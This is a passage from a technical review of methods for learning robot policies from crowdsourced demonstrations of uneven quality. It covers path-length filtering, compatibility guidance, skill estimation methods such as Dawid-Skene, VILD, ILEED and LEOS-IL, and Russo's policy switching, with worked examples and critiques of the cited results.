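Suppose the platform records the gripper's position 20 times a second. A gripper that moves at a steady 10 cm/s has a jitter of zero. One that alternates between 20 cm/s and standing still covers the same distance in the same time, but its speed changes by 20 cm/s every twentieth of a second, so its jitter is 400 cm/s². The platform measures rotation in similar ways.

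Path lengths can be compared fairly only between recordings from the same type of device. In the user study, phones produced longer paths than 3D mice, even though people made the smallest errors with phones in a separate precision test. A phone transmits every small movement of the hand, which lengthens the path.

Before training policies on the crowd's data, the researchers kept only demonstrations within the 50th percentile of path length, which presumably means the shorter half. They then tested four learning methods, with 50 rollouts per task:

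| Task | Recurrent network | Transformer | Action chunking | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| Put a banana in a drawer | 72% | 20% | 92% | 94% |
| Pour a ball into a bin | 68% | 36% | 36% | 54% |
| Stack three cubes | 0% | 0% | 60% | 58% |
| Assemble three parts | 36% | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| Kitchen task | 4% | 2% | 10% | 12% |

The kitchen task had the most hours of data, about 17, but the lowest success rate. The robot has to put bread in a pot, put the pot on a stove, turn on a switch, move the pot to a marked area and turn the switch off. A policy that completed each step 65% of the time would finish all five only about 12% of the time.

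Agarwal and colleagues say their results confirm that the filtering works. But neither the main paper nor its appendix includes a policy trained on the unfiltered recordings, so we can't tell from the results whether the filter helped. It may have done harm, because it can remove good methods that need a longer path. If 60% of contributors take a short route around a post and 40% take a longer one, keeping the shorter half removes the longer route completely. The filter may also remove many recordings in which the object started far from the gripper, leaving the policy fewer examples of that situation.

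### Feedback during recording

Some demonstrations are poor because the equipment limits what people can see and feel. In *HapticWorld* (2026), operators worked in a simulator that let them feel the forces on the robot. Policies trained on their data opened a real microwave and wiped a whiteboard, succeeding in 19 of 20 attempts at each task. Without force feedback during recording, successes fell to 14 for the microwave and 5 for the whiteboard, because operators who could not feel contact pressed too hard or too lightly.

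What the operator sees also affects both the demonstrations and the policy trained on them. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the image of a simulated robot hand with a few points and highlighted the ones on the thumb and index finger. Six novices with this view put a mug in a box in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 for six novices who saw the whole hand. However, the value of their recordings depended on what the policy could observe. Of the three views tested with novices, the points view produced the best policy (57.3% success) when the policy also received the points, but the worst (46.3%) when the policy received a 3D scan of the scene.

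Feedback can also come right after each recording. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) built software that writes advice on what to change in the next attempt. It caught 24 of 28 failed recordings and wrongly flagged 2 of 72 successful ones. It took 43 seconds per recording, or 20 if it started during the recording. An expert reviewer took 15 seconds. Only three novices took part in the pilot study, and nobody trained a policy on their recordings.

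### Asking contributors to match a base policy

An earlier method gives feedback on whether a contributor's approach fits the data that the robot already has. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, start with demonstrations from one skilled operator and train five networks on them. Together the networks form the base policy. The method then gives each new action $a$ in state $s$ a compatibility score between 0 and 1:

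$$M(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(s)$ is the action the base policy predicts. Novelty is the standard deviation of the five networks' predictions, and it tends to be high in states unlike those in the original data. The researchers set the thresholds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ using examples of compatible and incompatible demonstrations.

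Suppose the base policy steers a cart at −0.7 to pass a post on the left, and $\lambda$ is 0.35. A contributor who steers at −0.6 scores 0.97, while one who steers at +0.7 to pass on the right scores 0. If the cart is somewhere unfamiliar and the networks disagree by more than $\eta$, both contributors score 1. The method therefore penalises disagreement with the base policy only where that policy is confident.

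Contributors first watch five examples of the original operator's style. While they record, an indicator shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The system rejects a demonstration if more than 5% of its actions score 0, then shows the contributor the three least compatible parts, along with a similar demonstration from the original data.

The next table compares policies trained only on the original data with policies also trained on new contributors' demonstrations. The figures are averages across contributors.

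| Task | Original data only | New data without guidance | New data with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Putting a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Sliding a fried egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

Unguided contributors made the policy worse on all three tasks. On the egg task, the original operator tilted the pan forward, but some new contributors tilted it sideways. In one rollout, the robot moved sideways, then forward, and failed to get the egg onto the plate. Removing incompatible actions from the unguided data afterwards barely helped on the two simulated tasks, where success was 9.7% and 22.0%. Giving the policy a mixture output, which should have let it represent two methods, did not solve the problem either.

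The nut task provides the cleanest comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned 16 people to record with or without guidance. On the other two tasks, the same four people recorded first without guidance and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A smaller test suggests that the benefit of guidance depends on how people contribute. Four people let the robot attempt the nut task and took over only when it seemed to need help. Guidance improved the result for three of them, but average success was about 25.7% with or without it, well above the original 13.3%. People who step in only at difficult moments may have fewer chances to introduce a conflicting style.

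### The risk of losing valid alternatives

Gandhi and colleagues themselves raise the objection that steering everyone towards one method discards other good ones. Their example is whether to put milk or cereal in the bowl first. If cereal goes first in the original data, the system will push every later contributor to do the same, whatever they prefer.

They answer that the method is meant for tasks in which the choice of approach does not matter. For example, a gripper can reach a nut by moving across and then down, or down and then across. They add that contributors at least learn from the feedback when their approach conflicts with the existing data, so someone with a strong preference can decide whether to record more demonstrations of it. They leave ways of overriding the original data to future work.

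This is a reasonable answer for the nut, but less convincing when the alternative is better. The score measures agreement with the base policy rather than success, so a contributor with a faster method may get the same red light as one making a mistake. A robot that has learned only one route may also get stuck when something blocks that route.

However, contributors can be consistent without all using the same method. When Sun and colleagues brought participants back after two months, they asked each for 30 demonstrations of passing an obstacle on the left and 30 on the right. Policies learned from the trained group's demonstrations still used both routes, going left 42.5% of the time. They succeeded in 48.5% of attempts, compared with 24.5% for the untrained group's policies. But the researchers chose the two routes themselves and collected a full set of demonstrations for each, so this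 approach requires someone to identify the good methods in advance and pay for demonstrations of all of them.

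## Estimating how skilled each contributor is

Training and guiding contributors cannot improve recordings that already exist. Large collections often lack ratings of their contributors, but they may list who made each recording. Some researchers use these identities to estimate each contributor's skill while training the policy, so that the agent learns more from the better ones.

It makes sense to estimate contributors' skill and the best policy together because each estimate depends on the other. Someone who knew the best policy could grade contributors by how often they follow it, and someone who knew the grades could use them to weight the contributors and learn a better policy.

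Taking contributors' skill into account can reverse a majority decision. Suppose one driver picks the correct side of a post 90% of the time and five others each pick it 60% of the time. The first driver goes left and the other five go right, so a majority vote would choose right. If left and right are equally likely to be correct beforehand and the drivers err independently, the first driver's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for left, while the other five choices together give odds of only 1.5⁵ (about 7.6) to 1 for right. Left is therefore more likely to be correct, with a probability of about 54%.

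### Error rates without an answer key

The basic method predates robot learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often people make mistakes in patient records when the true answers are unknown. Five anaesthetists had used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale before an operation, and one of them rated every patient three times.

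Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the model as follows. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of patients whose true category is $k$, and let $\theta_{j,k,l}$ be the probability that rater $j$ gives rating $l$ to a patient in category $k$. If rater $j$ gives patient $i$ the rating $y_{ij}$, the probability of all the ratings is

$$\Pr(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

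The true categories do not appear in this formula because it sums over every possibility. To find the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make the ratings most probable, Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximisation (EM), which they describe as "slow but sure". EM alternates between estimating the true categories from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from the current categories.

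In a small example, three people, A, B and C, judge whether left or right is the better route in ten situations. All three agree in five situations, C disagrees with the other two in four, and B disagrees with the other two in one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each person has a single accuracy and that left and right are equally likely.

At first every vote counts equally, so a two-to-one majority has a two-thirds chance of being right. Scoring each person's votes against these probabilities gives estimated accuracies of 83% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. With those accuracies, the majority is 90% likely to be right when C disagrees but only 74% likely when B does. Scoring the votes again with these new probabilities gives 92%, 87% and 61%. After many rounds the estimates settle at 100%, 90% and 60%.

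Ten situations are far too few to establish that A never makes mistakes. Pullin and colleagues warn that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and they found similar overconfidence when they refitted the anaesthetists' data. Using only the best-fitting set of error rates, they calculated a 98% probability that one patient was in category 2. When they allowed for all the plausible error rates, this fell to 62%, with 38% for category 1.

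Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, extended the method to train a classifier at the same time. One of their problems was to recognise cancer in medical images from the opinions of several radiologists, because a biopsy is expensive and invasive. For image $i$, let $p_i$ be the classifier's probability of cancer, $a_i$ the probability of the radiologists' labels if the patient has cancer, and $b_i$ their probability if the patient does not. The updated probability of cancer is

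$$\mu_i = \frac{a_i p_i}{a_i p_i + b_i(1-p_i)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a 20% chance of cancer, but two radiologists who are each right 90% of the time both report it. Then $a_i$ is 0.81, $b_i$ is 0.01 and $\mu_i$ is about 0.95. The next step uses these probabilities to re-estimate the radiologists' error rates and retrain the classifier. The procedure can get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Raykar and colleagues suggest restarting it from different initial guesses.

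They also assume that radiologists make their mistakes independently, which they admit is not quite true. An advanced cancer is easy for everyone to see, so the radiologists' answers agree more often than you would expect from their separate error rates.

A policy that chooses between left and right is also a classifier. It maps states to actions just as a diagnostic classifier maps images to diagnoses, so it is natural to try the same method on demonstrations.

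### Why actions are harder than labels

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes three problems with estimating contributors' skill from their actions. First, two drivers rarely reach exactly the same state, whereas several radiologists can look at the same image. A careful driver may never end up on the verge, so the only recordings of what to do there may come from a clumsy driver, with nobody to compare them with. Second, a wrong turn changes the states that follow, unlike a wrong label, which has no effect on the next image. Third, there may be no single correct action, because the best policy can itself be a mixture, such as going left 60% of the time.

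Even if the skill estimates removed every mistake from the recordings, a cloned policy would still drift because of compounding error. In *VILD*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) tested a version of Raykar's approach adapted to continuous actions. It worked fairly well with poor demonstrations but was prone to this drift, and they concluded that the agent also needs to practise.

### VILD: a best action plus noise

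Tangkaratt and colleagues' own method, VILD, assumes that all contributors intend to do the right thing but carry it out with different amounts of error. In state $s$, contributor $k$ has in mind an action $a$ from the best policy, but performs a noisy version of it:

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}(a,\, C_k)$$

Here $C_k$ is the size of the contributor's noise, so a skilled contributor has a small $C_k$. The recordings contain $u$ but not $a$.

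Instead of cloning the actions, VILD learns a reward function and trains a policy to earn that reward. In each round of training:

1. The agent acts in its environment with a little added noise.
2. A network guesses the intended action behind each recorded one.
3. The method updates its estimate of each contributor's noise.
4. It raises the reward for the guessed actions and lowers the reward for the agent's own.
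5. The agent improves its policy by reinforcement learning with the new reward.

The guess in step 2 balances the reward against the distance from the recorded action:

$$q(a \mid s, u, k) \propto \exp\left(r(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{2}(u-a)^\top C_k^{-1}(u-a)\right)$$

Suppose the reward favours a steering value of −0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a contributor steered at −0.3. If that contributor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best guess at the intended action is −0.38, close to the recorded value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, the best guess is −0.62, because the recorded value is weaker evidence.

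VILD also samples skilled contributors more often when it updates the reward. If these two contributors supplied equal amounts of data, it would sample the steadier one 16 times as often. A partial correction reduces the steadier contributor's influence to about 8.5 times the other's.

Tangkaratt and colleagues created ten contributors by adding different amounts of noise to the actions of a trained agent. The tasks were to make simulated bodies move. The table gives average scores over five training runs when the noise was normally distributed, and higher scores are better.

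| Task | Best earlier method | VILD, equal sampling | VILD, favouring skilled contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,244 | 1,848 | 4,559 |
| Ant | 1,417 | 1,426 | 3,719 |
| Walker2d | 1,795 | 2,132 | 3,470 |
| Humanoid | 4,274 | 4,840 | 3,781 |

On Ant, a four-legged body, the noise model made almost no difference until VILD also sampled the skilled contributors more often. On Humanoid, this sampling lowered the score, possibly because it biases the updates.

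The estimated noise levels ranked the contributors accurately and were close to the true values, except for the least skilled contributors. This test favoured VILD, because the researchers had generated the mistakes in exactly the way it assumes. They also tried noise that changed over time and grew with the size of the action. VILD still beat the earlier methods on all four tasks when it sampled skilled contributors' data more often, but without this it lost to at least one earlier method on three of the four.

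### ILEED: skill that depends on the situation

VILD gives each contributor the same noise level everywhere, although someone may be good at one part of a task and poor at another. Beliaev and colleagues allow for this in ILEED. A network describes each state by a list of numbers, $f(s)$, that represents the skills it requires. Each contributor $i$ has a matching list, $\omega_i$, that represents their aptitude for each skill. The contributor's expertise in a state is

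$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\left(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The contributor follows the best policy $\pi^*$ to that extent and otherwise chooses among the $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions at random:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

With continuous actions, ILEED instead widens the bell curves of the best policy as expertise falls.

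Training adjusts the policy, the state descriptions and the aptitudes together to maximise the probability of the recorded actions. If every expertise level were 1, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning. ILEED can learn from recordings alone, without the agent practising. An optional task, predicting the description of the next state, helps the network learn which states are similar.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states and three actions. State 1 needs one skill, state 3 needs another, and state 2 needs both. Each cell gives the probabilities of the three actions.

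| State | Contributor 1 | Contributor 2 | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

Cloning averages the two contributors' behaviour. ILEED finds that contributor 2's behaviour in state 1 matches that of someone who follows the best policy one-seventh of the time and otherwise acts at random. It therefore learns from contributor 1 in state 1 and from contributor 2 in state 3.

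The data from state 1 alone would not be enough to reach this answer. The data would be exactly the same if the best policy in that state were to take the first action every time, and contributor 1 followed it 70% of the time and contributor 2 followed it 10% of the time.

State 2 rules this out because neither contributor ever takes the first action there, so neither can be acting at random. Since state 2 needs both skills, ILEED's formula implies that each contributor is close to perfect in at least one of the other states. For contributor 1, that must be state 1, because adding random actions to contributor 1's behaviour in state 3 could never produce contributor 2's stronger preference for the third action. This reasoning assumes that the skills each state needs are already known. In practice, ILEED has to learn them, which is hard when contributors have explored only some of the states.

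In one simulated test, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. One of the ten contributors was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. Cloning earned an average reward of 0.18, while ILEED earned 0.91, close to the 0.95 of the agent that the researchers used to make the data. But ILEED also earned more than cloning, 0.94 compared with 0.63, when all ten contributors were equally competent. Those contributors didn't differ in skill, so some of ILEED's advantage must have another cause.

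Beliaev and colleagues also used recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Earlier researchers had classed two of the operators as better, two as okay and two as worse. The table compares ILEED with cloning with a recurrent network, which takes earlier steps into account.

| Recordings used | Cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
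| Better operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED helped most when both operators came from the same group, and made no difference when the data included everyone. The opposite pattern would be more likely if ILEED worked mainly by separating skilled people from unskilled ones. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

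The skill estimates themselves did better in a test on chess endgames. Beliaev and colleagues divided players from an online chess site into five groups by rating, without giving ILEED the ratings. Its estimates put the groups in the right order, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the estimates for the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

ILEED's distinguishing feature is that it lets a contributor's skill vary with the state. None of these tests used this feature, because it did not improve the results. It did help in a simulated test with three contributors, each an expert in one of three games and almost random in the other two. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.70 in that test, compared with 0.19 without the state descriptions and 0.10 without the contributors' identities. Cloning also earned 0.10.

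### LEOS-IL: good and bad behaviour in different proportions

People rarely make mistakes by acting at random. Suppose drivers can turn left, turn right or go straight, and a beginner always goes straight where the best policy turns left. If the best policy never goes straight there, ILEED's model can give that action a probability of at most one-third. To explain the beginner's behaviour, training has to make the estimated best policy go straight sometimes, so the policy learns part of the mistake.

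Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to avoid this with LEOS-IL, which learns what bad behaviour looks like from the data. It treats each contributor's recordings as a mixture of state-action pairs from two sources, the best policy and an unknown weaker policy:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^*(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho^*$ and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ are how often each pair occurs under the best policy and the weaker policy, and $\alpha_i$ is contributor $i$'s expertise level. A contributor with $\alpha_i = 0.9$ supplies nine pairs from the best policy for every one from the weaker policy.

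In this model, all contributors mix the same two policies and differ only in the proportions. The weaker policy can contain systematic mistakes, such as always turning late, but the model cannot represent a contributor who makes a different kind of mistake from everyone else.

### From the contributor's identity to an optimality score

The recordings show who supplied each pair, but not whether it came from the best policy. LEOS-IL therefore trains a classifier to guess which contributor produced each pair. If a pair looks typical of the more skilled contributors, it probably came from the best policy.

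To turn this into an optimality score, the method uses a formula that links the score $x$ to the probability that the pair came from contributor $i$:

$$T_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_j w_j(x)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \mu_i\left[\alpha_i(1-\alpha')\,x + (1-\alpha_i)\,\alpha'\,(1-x)\right]$$

Here $\mu_i$ is contributor $i$'s share of the data. The target expertise $\alpha'$ is the share of optimal pairs to assume when calculating the score.

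Suppose two contributors with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1 supply equal amounts of data, and the target expertise is 0.5. The formula becomes

$$T_1(x) = \frac{0.4x + 0.05}{0.5} = 0.8x + 0.1$$

If the classifier gives contributor 1 a probability of 0.70, then $0.8x + 0.1 = 0.70$, and the optimality score is 0.75.

Counting gives the same result. Contributor 1 supplies 90% of the optimal pairs and 10% of the others, so a pair with a 75% chance of being optimal has a $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$ chance of coming from contributor 1. The classifier's probability should never go above 0.9 here, even for a pair that is certainly optimal.

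The signal gets weaker as the contributors become more alike. With expertise levels of 0.15 and 0.05, contributor 1's probability ranges only from 0.47 for a pair from the weaker policy to 0.75 for an optimal pair. If both levels are equal, the probability is 0.5 for every pair, so the classifier's output can't be used to estimate skill, even if both contributors are experts.

The target expertise also affects how to read the score. At a target of 0.5, a score of 0.75 means the pair is three times as common under the best policy as under the weaker one. If only a tenth of the recorded pairs are optimal, the actual chance that this pair is optimal is 25%.

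Pan and colleagues kept the target at 0.5 because it worked best in their tests. When they set it to the true value of 0.1 in the test with few optimal pairs, the method labelled every pair as suboptimal.

### Estimating expertise and scores in turn

The formula needs the expertise levels, which nobody knows at the start. LEOS-IL estimates them by alternating between two updates, much as Dawid and Skene did:

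1. Give each contributor a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the scoring network. It gives each pair a score, the formula converts the score into a probability for each contributor, and training makes the true contributor more probable.
3. Set each contributor's expertise level to the fraction of their pairs with a score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 counts a pair as optimal if its probability of being optimal is above 0.5, and as not optimal otherwise. If 4,100 of a contributor's 5,000 pairs are above 0.5, the contributor's new expertise level is 0.82. Standard EM would use the probabilities themselves, as Raykar and colleagues did.

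Because the method trains on its own labels, it can converge on a bad answer in which all the contributors look equally skilled. It therefore restarts if the variance of the estimated expertise levels is below 0.0005. In the test with a narrow range of skill, it needed about 3 to 10 attempts on average, depending on the task.

The check assumes that the contributors differ in skill. Six contributors spread evenly from 0.08 to 0.12 have a variance of about 0.0002, so the method would reject the correct answer.

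The method can also swap the labels of the two groups of pairs, so an expert checks five pairs and reverses the scores if most are wrong. In Pan and colleagues' tests, checking one pair worked about as well as checking five, but the method still needs an expert.

### Practising with the scores as rewards

The second stage trains a new policy by reinforcement learning. The agent never receives the task's true reward. Instead, its reward for a state-action pair with optimality score $f(s,a)$ is

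$$r(s,a) = -\log\left(1-f(s,a)\right)$$

A score of 0.5 earns about 0.69, a score of 0.75 earns 1.39 and a score of 0.99 earns 4.61.

The scoring network has so far seen only the contributors' recordings, and a new agent soon reaches states that are not in them. LEOS-IL therefore keeps training the scorer while the agent practises. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records what it does.
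2. The scorer trains on both the contributors' pairs and the agent's.
3. The scorer picks out the most promising share $k$ of the contributors' pairs and labels them as optimal.
4. The agent updates its policy with the new scores as rewards.

Step 2 trains the scorer to continue predicting which contributor supplied each pair, to give low scores to the agent's own behaviour, and to score blends of the agent's pairs and the supposedly optimal ones according to how much of each blend is optimal. For example, a blend that is 70% optimal should score about 0.7. Training on blends stops the scores from jumping suddenly between good and bad.

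Giving the agent low scores makes sense while it still performs poorly. As it improves, the scorer has to give low scores to behaviour that looks almost the same as the best demonstrations, so the scorer's labels become unreliable. LEOS-IL therefore stops relabelling once fewer than 30 pairs change in each of five consecutive rounds.

High scores do not guarantee that the agent behaves like the best contributor. A cart might earn more by circling a stretch of road with high scores than by finishing its route. Pan and colleagues proved that the highest-earning policy matches the best policy if every policy $\pi$ that the agent could learn satisfies

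$$\sum \frac{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)^2\, r(s,a)}{\rho^*(s,a)} \le \sum \rho^*(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

where the sums cover the pairs that occur under the best policy. This rules out policies that profit by concentrating on a few valuable pairs. The proof also needs perfect scores and an agent that stays within the situations in the recordings. These conditions would be hard to check for a real robot.

The experiments also involved extensive practice, with 200 rounds of 15,000 training steps, or 3 million steps in all. If each step required one new action, a robot acting 20 times a second would need about 42 hours.

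### Six contributors made from two policies

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated contributors rather than recordings by people. They trained one agent on each task with the true reward and saved two versions of it, one from early in training and one from the end. They then created six contributors by mixing state-action pairs from the two versions in different proportions, with 5,000 pairs per contributor.

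All six therefore share one kind of mistake, as the model assumes. In a real crowd, one person may turn too late, another may grip too hard and a third may use a sound but unusual method. A classifier could recognise each person by these habits without learning anything about their skill.

The mixing probably also makes good and bad pairs easier to tell apart. Each optimal pair comes from a run controlled entirely by the final checkpoint, so the scorer can use the state as well as the action. A stumbling body suggests that the pair came from the early checkpoint, whatever the action. A person who makes a mistake and then recovers well takes a good action in a bad state, and the simulated data contain few such cases, if any.

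In the general test, the contributors' expertise levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. LEOS-IL estimated these levels with average errors below 0.001 on the four main tasks, and labelled at least 99.9% of pairs correctly before the agent began to practise.

In the low-expertise test, the levels ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so only a tenth of all pairs were optimal. The estimates still ranked the contributors correctly but were too high, ranging from 0.148 to 0.246 on Ant. The scorer found nearly all of the 3,000 optimal pairs on that task but also labelled about 2,900 others as optimal.

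After practice and relabelling, the number of wrongly chosen pairs on Ant fell from about 2,900 to 53. Some of this improvement may come from how the researchers set $k$, the share of pairs to label as optimal. They gave the scorer the true share in each test, so it chose exactly 3,000 pairs.

The next table gives the average rewards. The last column shows a comparison agent trained only on the optimal pairs, which requires knowing in advance which pairs are optimal. It was trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell apart from the demonstrations.

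| Test and task | Best other method without that knowledge | LEOS-IL | GAIL on optimal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: Ant | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| General: HalfCheetah | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| General: Swimmer | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| General: Walker2d | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Low: Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Low: HalfCheetah | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Low: Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 |
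| Low: Walker2d | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

On every task, LEOS-IL's reward was at least 1.8 times that of the best other method, and in the general test it roughly matched GAIL trained on optimal pairs only. The weaker policy could explain much of its lead over ILEED, whose model treats mistakes as random. The comparison also included cloning and three versions of GAIL, but not VILD, which, like LEOS-IL, estimates each contributor's skill and lets the agent practise.

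LEOS-IL's results on HalfCheetah and Swimmer are weaker than they look. On HalfCheetah in the general test, LEOS-IL earned 8,751, below the demonstrations' average reward of 9,989 and far below the final checkpoint's 15,948. On Swimmer, ILEED averaged only 17 over its last five checkpoints, but its best checkpoint earned 345, more than LEOS-IL's 305. Picking that checkpoint requires the true reward, but its score suggests that ILEED learned the task and then unlearned it. On the other three tasks, LEOS-IL scored well above even ILEED's best checkpoint.

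Pan and colleagues also tested the method on Ant with parts removed. Without relabelling, the reward in the low-expertise test fell from 5,932 to 3,316. When relabelling continued to the end, it was 1,018. Results were similar with anywhere from two to eight contributors.

The reward depended heavily on $k$. In the low-expertise test on Ant, labelling 5% of pairs as optimal gave a reward of 5,888, almost the same as using the true share of 10%. Labelling 15% gave 3,663 and labelling 20% gave 1,757. Someone with a real crowd would not know the true share and might take it from the method's own estimates of expertise. Those estimates average about 20% on this task, so using them would have lost most of the benefit. Choosing a value that is probably too low is safer.

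## Letting the agent choose one contributor at each step

VILD, ILEED and LEOS-IL all assume that there is one best policy, which every contributor follows to some extent. This assumption makes little sense when contributors have different destinations. Even an expert who knows the fastest way to the station can help a passenger going to the hospital only on the roads that the two trips share.

In Russo's *On the crowdsourcing of behaviors for autonomous agents* (2020), the agent instead reassesses contributors at every step by how well they suit its own task. Contributors supply finished policies rather than demonstrations, and they don't need to know what the agent is trying to do. The agent solves a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems over time, without estimating anyone's skill or training a model.

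### What the agent minimises

A policy here gives the probability of each next state. For a car driving between junctions, for example, the state is the junction it has reached. Its *target behaviour* is the distribution over paths it should stay close to, such as one that favours its passengers' usual route. The car also receives a reward $r_k(x_k)$ for being at junction $x_k$ at step $k$, which might be low where traffic is heavy.

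For a trip of $N$ steps, the agent looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that minimises

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1(X_1) + r_2(X_2) + \dots + r_N(X_N)\right]$$

where $p$ is the target behaviour. The cost rises as the agent's paths move away from the target and falls as it earns more reward, so it can be negative.

The agent cannot choose just any behaviour, because it has to build one from the contributors' policies $\pi^{(i)}$:

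$$\pi_k(x_k \mid x_{k-1}) = \sum_i \alpha_k^{(i)}\, \pi_k^{(i)}(x_k \mid x_{k-1}), \qquad \alpha_k^{(i)} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_k^{(i)} = 1$$

The mixing weights $\alpha$ say how much each contributor's policy counts, and they can change with the step and the state.

### Why the answer is a switch

The difficult part of the cost is the KL divergence of a mixture, because it contains the logarithm of a sum. Russo replaces it with an upper bound that is easier to minimise:

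$$D_{KL}\Big(\sum_i \alpha^{(i)} \pi^{(i)} \,\Big\|\, p\Big) \le \sum_i \alpha^{(i)}\, D_{KL}\left(\pi^{(i)} \,\|\, p\right)$$

The left side can be smaller because two contributors may depart from the target in opposite directions, and mixing them cancels some of the difference. The right side is a weighted average of the contributors' divergences, which are fixed. The expected reward is also a weighted average of the contributors' expected rewards, so the whole problem is now linear in the weights.

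A weighted average of the contributors' costs can never be lower than the smallest of those costs, so the agent does best to give the lowest-cost contributor a weight of one and everyone else zero. This is called *switching*, because the agent follows exactly one contributor at each step, chosen based on the current state.

Suppose the car can take road A or road B next. The table gives the probabilities and the resulting costs.

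| | Road A | Road B | Cost with no reward | Cost with a reward of 2 for road B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Contributor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.037 | −0.163 |
| Contributor 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.832 | −0.768 |

Without a reward, the car follows the contributor with the smallest divergence from the target. This is contributor 1, whose divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.2) = 0.037$. A reward of 2 for road B averages 0.2 under contributor 1 and 1.6 under contributor 2. Subtracting these averages from the divergences gives contributor 2 the lower total. The car switches to contributor 2 once the reward exceeds about 1.14.

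The bound can be loose. In the same example, mixing the two contributors equally gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The true divergence of this mixture from the target is 0.159, but the bound is 0.434. The switch can therefore miss a mixture that is better than any single contributor. Garrabé, Lamberti and Russo (2023) proved in *Optimal Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents via Data Composition* that the exact problem is convex under a mild condition, and they found the best mixture. Russo had stated that the problem is not convex, which would make it hard to solve.

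Some agents have to pick one source instead of mixing several, for example when each source is a different simulator. Garrabé and Russo (2021), in *On the design of autonomous agents from multiple data sources*, proved that the switch is exactly optimal for these agents, because the two sides of the inequality are equal when one weight is one and the rest are zero.

### Working backwards from the end

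Choosing the cheapest contributor for the next step alone would be short-sighted, because a pleasant road can lead into a traffic jam. Russo's algorithm therefore starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state $x_{k-1}$, it calculates a cost for every contributor:

$$a_k^{(i)}(x_{k-1}) = D_{KL}\left(\pi_k^{(i)} \,\|\, p_k\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^{(i)}}\left[\bar r_k(X_k)\right]$$

Both distributions are conditional on $x_{k-1}$. The adjusted reward $\bar r_k$ includes the consequences of reaching a state:

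$$\bar r_k(x_k) = r_k(x_k) - \min_i a_{k+1}^{(i)}(x_k), \qquad \bar r_N(x_N) = r_N(x_N)$$

The algorithm stores the cheapest contributor for each state, moves back one step and repeats.

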